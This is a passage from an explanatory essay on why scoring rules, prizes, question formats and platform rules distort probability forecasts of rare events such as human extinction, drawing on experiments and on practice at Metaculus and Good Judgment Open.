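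A second game made hedging obvious. Two players each chose X or Y and guessed the other's choice. They earned money for their choices only if those choices differed, and each earned money for a correct guess. A player who chose X and guessed that the partner would choose X was certain to succeed in exactly one task. When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 players (32.5%) made a choice and a confident guess that fitted this strategy, compared with 12 of 74 (16.2%) when only one paid. The difference is borderline statistically significant, but the questionnaires support it, as 15 of the 40 explained how to hedge, compared with two of the 74. Some players didn't hedge but expected others to, and chose accordingly.

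People may therefore exploit a chance to hedge only when it is obvious. The advantage of a low forecast for extinction is easy to see once someone mentions it, as a Metaculus user did publicly, so the first game offers little reassurance that people won't hedge when they forecast extinction.

Random payment can't solve that problem either. It worked for Blanco and colleagues because they controlled both sources of income, but no organiser controls what a forecaster would lose in a catastrophe. Armantier and Treich add that outside stakes are likely to be far larger than payments for forecasts, and that organisers typically can't observe them. A forecaster with no stake at first can also acquire one after making the forecast.

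### Two corrections for attitudes to risk

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, correct each person's reports instead of changing the payments. The method has three steps:

1. The experimenter pays the person by a scoring rule for reports about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls.
2. The experimenter draws a curve showing what the person reports for each known probability.
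3. The person reports on the event of interest, and the experimenter uses the curve in reverse to find the belief behind the report.

Suppose someone's curve matches the one for Armantier and Treich's control group, so that the person reports 10% for a dice outcome with a 3% chance. If the same person reports a 10% chance that a company will fail, the experimenter infers that the person believes the chance is 3%.

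Armantier and Treich point out that the correction can depend on which dice events the experimenter uses. A report of 22% implies a belief of about 14% with their control group's curve for simple events, but 3% with the curve for sums of dice.

The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed the other correction in 2013. Their binarized scoring rule pays a single fixed prize and uses the report to set the chance of winning it:

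chance of winning = 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens, 1 − r² if it does not.

The organiser waits for the outcome, looks up the corresponding chance and holds a lottery. To a forecaster who believes q, the overall chance of winning is

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)(1 − r²) = 1 − [q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²].

The expression in the last pair of square brackets is the expected Brier penalty, which is lowest when r = q. An honest report therefore gives the forecaster the best chance of winning the prize, whatever their attitude to risk.

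Neither correction works when the event would make the reward worthless. Dice rolls show how a person handles risk when money is equally useful after every roll, but not what money would be worth to that person after a catastrophe. If forecasters report 0% because the reward would be worthless after extinction, Offerman and colleagues' curve will convert every such report to a belief of 0%. The lottery fails because a winning ticket would be worthless too. Armantier and Treich note that lottery tickets can deal with outside stakes in theory, but only if the organiser also pays those stakes in tickets, which is possible for a laboratory bonus but not for a person's life.

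### When organisers explain the incentives

The binarized rule also works poorly for ordinary events. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on undergraduates in Pittsburgh, with about 60 in each group. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn. The students saw the chance that it would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and then had to report it. The prize was $8. All the groups learned that an accurate report would maximize their chance of winning, but one group also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report.

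Students who saw the numbers gave a false report 41.5% of the time, against 21.7% for those who didn't. Only 15% of them were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of the others. Their errors also tended towards 50%, unlike the other group's. Giving students a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%. In another group, which learned its chances of winning only after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

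Measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Some students explained that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected. Misreporting also lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly, from 84% to 83% for a student who believes the probability is 80% and reports 70%. The temptation to misreport can be stronger for a rare event. Someone who believes the probability is 1% and reports 11% raises the chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and lowers it by just over one percentage point if it doesn't.

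Danz and colleagues found the same problem when participants formed their own beliefs instead of being given probabilities. They asked students in California how likely they were to come first of four in an adding contest. When students didn't see the numerical incentives, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well, but when students did see them, the gap was only four points and not statistically significant. A researcher who studied only the second group might have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

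Other payment methods have the same defect. Under the ordinary Brier score, showing people the incentives increased the share of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found a similar result with a method that gives people either a bet on the event or a lottery with a known chance of winning, depending on their report and a random number. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such experiments and concludes that the most popular methods discourage truthful reports in practice.

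Danz and colleagues gave one further group in Pittsburgh a short verbal description of how the lottery worked, without the chances attached to each report, and 24.5% of the group's reports were false. Forecasting organisers can therefore be open about the procedure without drawing attention to the small trade-offs that tempt people to misreport.

### Forecasts influenced by hope

Someone who wants a particular outcome may state a probability they don't believe. Blanco and colleagues mention the economist Edi Karni's example of a surgeon worried about his reputation who is asked how an operation is likely to turn out. Wanting an outcome may also change the belief itself, so that even an honest report is wrong.

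For *Hope Over Experience* (2011), Massey, Simmons and Armor collected predictions from American football fans every week of the 2008 season. The fans had a financial incentive to be accurate and saw the results each week, but they remained too optimistic about the teams they liked. Their optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

If the same thing happens with extinction, people will underestimate its probability before any scoring rule has an effect, because almost everyone hopes that humanity will survive. Paying the reward in every outcome wouldn't correct this error. But football fans predict fairly even contests and can enjoy their hopes all week, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people judge very rare disasters, where fear could also raise the estimate.

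### Asking without payment

Paying forecasters nothing for accuracy avoids promising a reward they couldn't collect after extinction, but unpaid forecasters may not make an effort. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied people who traded on geopolitical events in a prediction market. Before every trade, participants stated how likely they thought the event was. When the researchers combined these probabilities using methods that had worked well in earlier studies, the forecasts were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Participants earned nothing for their stated probabilities, but they were trading play money to compete for places on a leaderboard, so they still had a reason to study the questions.

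Experiments that directly compare reports with and without payment for accuracy have had mixed results. Armantier and Treich's flat-fee group was less biased than their groups paid for accuracy, and they cite an earlier experiment that found no difference between a flat fee and the Brier score. But Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which reports were better when people were paid for accuracy, and Lehmann's review describes an experiment on low-probability events in which scoring improved accuracy.

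Combining many forecasts can reduce the random noise that Armantier and Treich found in unpaid answers, but it can't remove a bias that most forecasters share, such as wishful thinking. Unpaid questions are therefore most promising when an organiser can ask many people who already have reasons to think carefully about the subject.

### Rewards that depend on survival

None of these experiments on stakes made the reward worthless if the event happened. Participants in Ouagadougou and Pittsburgh could collect and spend their winnings whatever the dice or urns showed. The events were also fairly likely by the standards of existential risk. The least likely had a 3% chance in Ouagadougou and a 20% chance in Pittsburgh.

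In both places, paid participants tended to overstate the probability of unlikely events. This tendency doesn't necessarily cancel the incentive to understate the probability of extinction. A risk-averse person overstates an unlikely event's probability to receive a larger payment if it happens, but has no reason to do so for extinction, which would make the payment worthless. Confusion or a habit of giving middling answers could still raise the reported probability of extinction, but the experiments don't show by how much.

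The bonuses in Burkina Faso are the closest test of how people report probabilities when a payment is worth more to them in one outcome than in another. They lowered the reported probabilities of likely events much more clearly than those of rare ones. But a bonus makes an extra franc only somewhat less valuable, while extinction would make it worthless, so the lack of a clear effect at a probability of 3% doesn't show that forecasters would ignore the larger difference.

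An experimenter could test the incentive more directly by paying Brier rewards for forecasts of dice rolls only when the event didn't happen. A participant who cared only about money would then do best to report 0%, even for an event with a 90% chance. The share of participants who reported 0% would show how many people exploit a missing penalty for real money paid the same day.

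## Why small probabilities are weakly rewarded and hard to state

Forecasters of rare events have little to gain from precision, even when the organiser is certain to pay and the money is worth the same in every outcome. In the XPT, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Yet a forecaster who believes 3% and reports 0.38% adds only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to the expected Brier penalty. If a perfect forecast earned $100 and the worst possible one earned nothing, this misreport would cost the forecaster about seven cents on average.

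The Brier cost depends only on the gap between report and belief, so a forecaster who believes 50% and reports 47.38% loses the same seven cents. Under the logarithmic score, the expected cost of a misreport is

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − r)],

which also depends on how close the two numbers are to zero. For a belief of 3% and a report of 0.38%, it is 0.0620 − 0.0259, or about 0.036.

| Belief | Report | Expected Brier cost | Expected logarithmic cost |
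|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.38% | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.0007 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 11% | 0.152 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |

Reporting 11% when you believe 50% understates the odds by a factor of about eight, as does reporting 0.38% when you believe 3%. But the expected penalty for the first is over 200 times as large under the Brier score and 13 times as large under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score therefore discourages understatement at 3% much more than the Brier score does, but its effect also fades as events become rarer. Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes 0.1% and reports 0.01% has about the same expected loss as someone who believes 50% and reports 47.4%.

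The logarithmic score's advantage disappears for extinction because forecasters can be penalised only if humanity survives, and in that case a lower report always receives a smaller penalty. If both rules are scaled so that a report of 50% receives a penalty of 1 when humanity survives, lowering a report from 3% to 0.38% reduces the penalty by 0.0035 under the Brier score and by 0.038 under the logarithmic score. An organiser who switched from the Brier score to the logarithmic score to sharpen forecasts of extinction would make this understatement about eleven times as rewarding.

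### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose one forecaster says 3% on every question in a long series of independent questions, another says 0.38%, and one of them is right. On a single question, the lower forecast will probably score better whoever is right, because the event probably won't happen. Over 20 questions, if the true probability is 3%, there is still a 54% chance that none of the events happens and the 0.38% forecaster scores better.

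An evaluator needs 208 questions to tell a forecaster who says 3% from one who says 0.38% with at most a 5% chance of error either way. About six events should happen if 3% is right, and fewer than one if 0.38% is right, so the evaluator can choose the 3% forecaster if at least three events happen and the 0.38% forecaster otherwise. By the same standard, 13 questions are enough to tell a forecaster who says 50% from one who says 11%.

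The choice of scoring rule also affects which forecaster ranks first. Over 208 questions, the logarithmic score ranks the 3% forecaster above the 0.38% forecaster if at least three events happen, but the Brier score requires four. The Brier score therefore favors the wrong forecaster about 13% of the time if 3% is right, and less than 1% of the time if 0.38% is right. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared many strictly proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly between rules. Researchers had often reported that the choice made little difference, but they had usually tried only a few popular rules.

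Seismologists face the same problem even though they have far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulates forecasts for events with a true probability of 0.1%, using between 2,000 and 20,000 separate opportunities for an earthquake. It recommends checking, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish the forecasts. For ordinary geopolitical questions, a participant in Tetlock's original forecasting project estimates in *the forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish consistent accuracy from lucky guesses, a record that took that project nine months to collect.

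Nobody can assemble 208 independent questions about human extinction. Questions about smaller disasters are easier to find, but one war or financial crisis could settle many of them at once, and a run of quiet years makes every low forecast look good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports this effect on the XPT's short-term questions, where simple algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't occur.

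*Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?*, an online forum discussion, suggests getting around the problem by looking for an underlying disagreement about a question with less extreme probabilities. Suppose two people agree that a certain kind of accident would have a 6% chance of causing extinction, but one thinks the accident has a 50% chance of happening and the other 6.3%. Their forecasts of extinction by this route are then 3% and 0.38%. Reporting the other person's number for the accident itself would worsen either person's expected Brier score by 0.19, nearly 280 times as much as on the extinction question.

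This method requires the two sides to disagree about what will happen soon. In a post about the next steps after the XPT, Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute report that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-term questions even when they disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to predict. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show which side is right about 2100.

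### Limits on reports and on penalties

A forecasting website may refuse reports below a certain minimum, such as 1%. Someone who believes the probability is 0.38% and someone who believes it is one in a million then both do best to enter 1%, the closest number allowed. If more than half the forecasters believe the probability is below 1%, the site's median will be exactly 1%, however low their beliefs are. A forecaster who believes 3% but ignores the penalty for missing an extinction will also enter 1%, and the organiser can't distinguish this strategic report from a sincere one.

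Organisers who use the logarithmic score have to limit its infinite penalty. One option is to cap the penalty at 4.6, the amount for a report of 1% if the event happens, while still rewarding lower reports if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% then has an expected penalty of 0.098 for reporting honestly and 0.092 for reporting zero. Under this rule, everyone whose belief is below about 2.7% does best to report zero, even though the cap only affects penalties for reports below 1%.

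The other option is to score every report below 1% as if it were 1%, whether or not the event occurs. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% then has no incentive to report zero. But reports of 0.9%, 0.01% and zero all receive the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to work out which is closest to their belief.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends the unlimited penalty as realistic in some circumstances, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt and can't keep betting. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1 and so needs no cap, but differences between tiny probabilities barely affect it. A forecaster who believes one in a thousand but reports one in a million raises their expected penalty by about a millionth of the maximum, or a tenth of a cent when the maximum is $1,000.

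### Whether scoring still improves forecasts of rare events

If forecasters responded only to the expected value of their reward, scoring should do little to improve forecasts of rare events. *Improving Low-Probability Judgments*, by Pavel Atanasov, Consigny, Karger, Schoenegger, Budescu and Tetlock, tested the effect of scoring. According to Lehmann, it compared answers given without a reward for accuracy with answers given under the Brier score and under proxy scoring. Proxy scoring compares a forecast with other people's combined forecast instead of with the outcome. It made answers significantly more accurate than no reward did, and worked about as well as the Brier score.

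People may work harder because someone will grade them, without calculating the penalty for an error. Extra effort would improve their beliefs, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the unrewarded forecasters were hiding what they thought. Proxy scoring also gives steadier feedback about small probabilities. Under the Brier score, if the true probability is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% gets a better score than one who honestly reports 3% in 97% of cases. Under proxy scoring, if the comparison group's combined forecast is 3%, the lower report always gets the worse score.

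The experiment is evidence that scoring can improve forecasts of rare events despite the tiny sums at stake. It doesn't measure the effect of scoring when the event would destroy the reward, because the researchers needed known answers to judge accuracy.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

How organisers ask for a small probability can matter far more than how they pay for it. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities and asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The examples included the chances of getting tails in a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

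| Event by 2100 | Median percentage answer | Median "1 in X" answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Human extinction by 2100 is 15,000 times as likely as a person's death from lightning according to the percentage answers, but 50 times less likely according to the "1 in X" answers. The typical answer about AI was still about half the typical answer about all causes, so the respondents' sense of which risk was larger seems to have changed much less between formats than their numbers did.

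One explanation for this result is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards numbers they have just seen. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT report, one commenter argued that asking for a percentage draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while giving examples in the millions draws them towards tiny fractions. The commenter also thought that "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high, so people who want to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely may choose very different numbers.

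The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Another participant in the discussion suspected that the examples mattered more and proposed two further surveys. In one, respondents would give percentages after seeing the same rare events, with death from lightning written as 0.0003%. In the other, they would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die or dying in a car accident. If the answers stayed near 1 in 15 million in the first survey and rose to a few per cent in the second, the examples would be the cause.

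Incentives are a poor explanation for the effect of format, because the format doesn't change what anyone would gain or lose from extinction. The incentives would also have to be implausibly strong. Lowering a report from 5% to 1 in 15 million divides the odds by about 790,000, so a reward would have to be worth about 790,000 times less after extinction than before it. A reward that is worth nothing after extinction meets this condition. But if a forecaster also dislikes misreporting, as in the earlier calculation about Metaculus points, the points would have to matter about 790,000 times as much as honesty. By comparison, when Armantier and Treich multiplied their payments by ten, the reported odds of a 3% event rose by a factor of just over four.

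The format effect is large, so it is risky to infer strategic reporting from a low forecast. A superforecaster's 1% might be a sincere belief, a strategic understatement or the smallest number that came to mind on a percentage scale. The experts and superforecasters in the XPT answered the same tournament's questions, so format could explain the experts' higher numbers only if it affected one group more than the other.

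An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants than among the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, but said the implications for policy would still be enormous if a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, which would reduce a median of 1% to 1 in 100,000.

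Agreement between surveys doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) also found a median estimate of 5% for extinction this century among its American participants. Across its studies, which had 2,147 participants in the United States and China, people thought the chance would need to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. They may have meant 5% literally and given other problems great weight, or they may have used "5%" to mean "unlikely".

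Morris and the institute describe two opposite errors that people make with tiny probabilities. People usually ignore a very unlikely event, as if its probability were zero, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. Asking may therefore change what a survey is meant to measure.

The institute planned to test whether well-rewarded top forecasters could make consistent judgments about tiny probabilities, and whether those judgments were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers knew the answer. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. This would at least make people notice the conflict if their percentage answer implied "much higher" and their "1 in X" answer implied "much lower".

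### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Morris and the institute summarise an argument made by some advocates of the precautionary principle. If forecasters can't reliably distinguish a 0.001% chance of catastrophe from a 0.000001% chance, society should treat the lower forecast as if it were the higher one and be much more careful with new technologies. One reader of their post objected that people seldom think about events as rare as one in 100 million, so they are probably more likely to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% than the other way round. If so, the forecasts already err on the side of caution.

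A related argument is about whether accuracy scores suit extreme events. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare events, has long criticised yes-or-no forecasts for leaving out how bad the event would be. He and Tetlock wrote a paper in 2013 on the difference between predicting whether something will happen and being exposed to its consequences, but they later disagreed in print about how much forecasting tournaments can contribute.

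To see Taleb's point, suppose two forecasters both say there is a 5% chance of a war that kills more than ten million people. Beyond ten million, one thinks the probability of exceeding a given death toll falls by a factor of 4 each time the toll doubles, while the other thinks it falls by a factor of 2.14. If these patterns continue without limit, the average toll of a war above the threshold is 20 million for the first forecaster and 110 million for the second. They will receive the same score on the question whatever happens, although the second expects more than five times as many deaths.

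This objection is weaker for extinction, because the number of deaths isn't in doubt once the event is defined. But overestimating the risk can still have very different consequences from underestimating it. The Brier score gives the same expected penalty for an estimate that is two percentage points too high as for one that is two points too low, but a needless precaution usually does far less harm than a preventable extinction.

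According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply from Tetlock's side, superforecasting research tries to identify as many real events as possible with few false alarms, while Taleb and his co-authors want to alert people to threats to whole systems, even if most of the alarms turn out to be false. The reply asks how Taleb's group can justify such an extreme trade-off without at least tacitly judging the probabilities.

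The question is hard to avoid when deciding whether to take a precaution. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above C/L. When the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%, and forecasts of 0.38% and 3% both justify the precaution. When the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%, and only the 3% forecast justifies it. Someone who would take the precaution at either ratio is acting as if the probability were at least 1%. An infinite loss would justify any precaution against any possible threat, including precautions that create dangers of their own.

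Scoring rules can take account of such decisions. Imagine charging a forecaster for the mistakes of a person who acts whenever the forecast r is above a threshold c. A needless precaution costs c and a missed disaster costs 1 − c. Adding up these charges over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2 on each, gives

2∫₀ʳ c dc = r² if the event doesn't happen,
2∫ᵣ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − r)² if it does.

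This is the Brier score, which gives every threshold equal weight. Only 2.6% of the thresholds lie between 0.38% and 3%, so it barely distinguishes the two forecasts. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/[c(1 − c)], which is much larger near zero. An evaluator who cares mainly about catastrophes can put even more weight on low thresholds, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds has some weight and the total charges are finite.

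Reweighting the thresholds answers part of Taleb's objection for disasters that recur, such as floods and epidemics. It is better than praising whoever warned of the disasters that happened, because that would recreate the forecaster's dilemma that Lerch and colleagues demonstrated.

*False Dichotomy Alert*, which Tetlock co-authored, concedes that it is unclear how much the methods that improved ordinary forecasts can improve probability judgments of rare, high-impact events. Tournament organisers had mostly picked questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%, where they could expect to learn something from the results. The XPT's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock also co-authored, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

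## Rankings, prizes and long delays

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who receives the score itself does best in expectation by reporting honestly, but most forecasting contests convert scores into other rewards, such as titles and prizes. In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's geopolitical tournament, the top 2% of forecasters earned the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, gives prizes to the highest-ranked entries. A contestant who wants a prize needs to finish ahead of other people, and a dishonest report often gives a better chance of doing so than an honest one.

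### A prize for first place

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters, who believe the probability of an event is 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the one who says 80% wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

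When an event is rare, the same kind of prize pushes reports towards zero. Suppose a forecaster believes a war has a 5% chance of happening and expects her only rival to say 3%. If she reports 5%, she wins only if the war happens. Reporting 2% would let her win if there is no war, which raises her chance of winning from 5% to 95% by her own estimate. If the organiser also paid up to $100 according to the Brier score, the lower report would cost her nine cents on average, so any bonus above ten cents for beating her rival would make it worthwhile.

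Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who each want a good score and also value beating the other. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, and they showed how a decision maker can revise the reported probabilities to allow for this exaggeration.

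With more contestants, a prize for first place can instead inflate forecasts of a disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose 29 contestants all report 0% for such a disaster, and a thirtieth believes its probability is 5%. If she also reports 0%, she has a one in 30 chance (about 3.3%) of winning a random tie-break. Reporting anything higher gives her an outright win if the disaster happens, which she thinks has a 5% chance. Contestants have no such reason to inflate forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect the prize.

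Some contestants plan their entries this way. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Adding questions weakens the incentive to distort forecasts, because a gamble on one question then has less effect on the ranking. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest in which 30 ordinary forecasters compete against one who knows the exact odds. Forecasters answer each question with a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. With five questions, the perfect forecaster finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time by being honest and 17.3% of the time by distorting two answers. After about ten questions, distorting a single answer helps much less.

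*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) gives a counterexample to the common assumption among forecasters that a long enough contest restores honesty. It also shows that two contestants will be nearly truthful when both think they could win and both are uncertain enough about the result. A contestant who is far behind near the end doesn't meet these conditions.

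### A lottery instead of a first prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must do equally well.

Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. For one question and n forecasters, it works as follows:

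1. The organiser gives each forecaster a score of 1 minus the Brier penalty, so that scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Each forecaster starts with a 1/n chance of the prize.
3. The organiser adjusts that chance according to how the forecaster's score compares with everyone else's:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

4. The organiser draws the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

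A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she has the best chance of winning when she maximizes her own expected score, which she does by reporting her belief. In the first example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter because there is only one prize.

If each forecaster's chance of winning were their score divided by the total, forecasters would have an incentive to overstate unlikely outcomes. Everyone's score tends to be low after a surprise, so the total is smaller and any given score earns a larger share of it.

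The lottery barely rewards skill. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of 100 has at most a 2% chance. Differences in the chance of winning are even smaller when the events are rare. For example, if a forecaster believes an event has a 5% probability and her only rival reports 3%, she has a 50.02% chance of winning if she reports 5% and a 50% chance if she copies the rival.

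With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's small advantage accumulates, and her chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows, though it may take a great many. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) compares how many questions different contests need to pick out a nearly optimal forecaster. If the field grows from 10 people to 100, the number required doubles when the highest score wins and everyone is honest, but grows 200-fold under the best guarantee then known for a truthful contest.

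The repeated lottery guarantees honesty only if forecasters also believe that the questions are independent. Questions about catastrophes are often too closely linked to meet this condition. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) studies contests with linked questions and uses a weaker standard, approximate truthfulness, which requires every sensible report to lie within a fixed distance of the forecaster's belief. This standard is less useful for tiny probabilities, because a margin of one percentage point would allow a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9% to report zero.

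Sempere and Lawsen point out that a lottery for money may not remove the incentive to exaggerate if forecasters care more about the prestige of a high rank. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous. They also found that contests discourage people from sharing what they know. One of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing information helped competitors.

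### Questions that can close early

Good Judgment Open lets people update their forecasts every day. When Sempere and Lawsen examined its rules, the site averaged each forecaster's daily Brier penalties and multiplied the average by a participation rate, the fraction of the question's duration for which the person had a forecast in place. They proved that this score isn't proper, even though the Brier score is.

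The problem arises when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a deal has a 10% chance of going through in exactly two weeks, and otherwise can't happen at all. The question is due to close after a year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and, if the deal fails, zero for the other 50. If the deal succeeds, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole of the forecaster's score. If it fails, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected penalty is

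0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest at

r = 0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (2/52)] ≈ 74%.

Someone who believes 10% therefore does best to report 74%. The early forecast counts 26 times as much if the answer is "yes", which has the same effect as a state-weight ratio of 26. There is no upper limit to this ratio. For an event that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question, a forecaster who believes 1% should report about 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, but its own formula gives 88%.)

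Most disasters could happen at any time, which makes the distortion smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening while a question is open, spread evenly over that time. When a hundredth of the time has passed, the best report is about 19.5% and the honest one is about 5.0%. When a tenth has passed, they are about 10.8% and 4.5%. Sempere and Lawsen mention a crisis as the case where this would matter most. If Good Judgment had asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis whether there would be a nuclear exchange within two years, its rule would have rewarded inflated answers when accurate ones were most valuable.

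Sempere and Lawsen have little evidence that the rule affected real forecasts. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the crowd's early forecasts looked too high. They doubt that anyone inflated the forecasts deliberately, and think forecasters may have learned the habit from their scores. Good Judgment told them that it knew about the flaw and had raised it during the original government-funded tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The platform that professional superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

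The remedy is to fix each day's weight in advance. If a one-year question closes after two weeks, those two weeks should still count for only 2/52 of a full score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a similar rule, in which the site gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, and includes the zeros in the average. Metaculus calls this "score truncation", although Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice of shortening the period.

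Good Judgment Open appears not to have made the change. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in August 2023, defines the participation rate as the percentage of "possible days" on which a person had an active forecast. Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date generally close once it happens, and the FAQ has no rule for counting later days as possible days. The site now ranks people by how much their penalty differs from the crowd's median, but a forecaster can't change the median, so the incentive is the same.

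### Points for taking part

A score can also be proper and still encourage careless forecasts. In 2021 the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo complained that Metaculus awarded points for almost any participation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, forecasters gained points on many questions even when they were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would outscore someone who spent an hour on a single question.

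Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and that accurate predictions still earned far more points. The best strategy for a lazy forecaster was to copy the crowd's current forecast, which leaves the crowd's forecast unchanged. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the crowd.

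Copying still does some harm because it makes the crowd look more certain than it is. Sempere and Lawsen add that it slows the crowd's response to news, since people who copy a forecast seldom update it. On a question about extinction, where little news arrives and nobody expects feedback, a thousand forecasts of 1% might include only a few dozen independent judgments.

In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with two variants of the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, so a constant 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. Copying the crowd still tends to earn a positive score on both, because the crowd's median is better than most individual forecasts. *Metaculus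 introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* explains that one leaderboard adds up Baseline scores across questions, so forecasters can still gain by forecasting more questions. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions, which makes copying harder.

Since March 2024, each forecaster's share of a tournament's prize money has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and people with negative totals receive nothing. Metaculus considers this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. The algebra shows why the number matters. If a forecaster has S points from other questions and gains x on one more, the squared total is

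(S + x)² = S² + 2Sx + x².

When S is large, the middle term dominates, so the forecaster should maximise the average value of x by being honest. When S is small, the last term matters more, and it rewards big swings in either direction.

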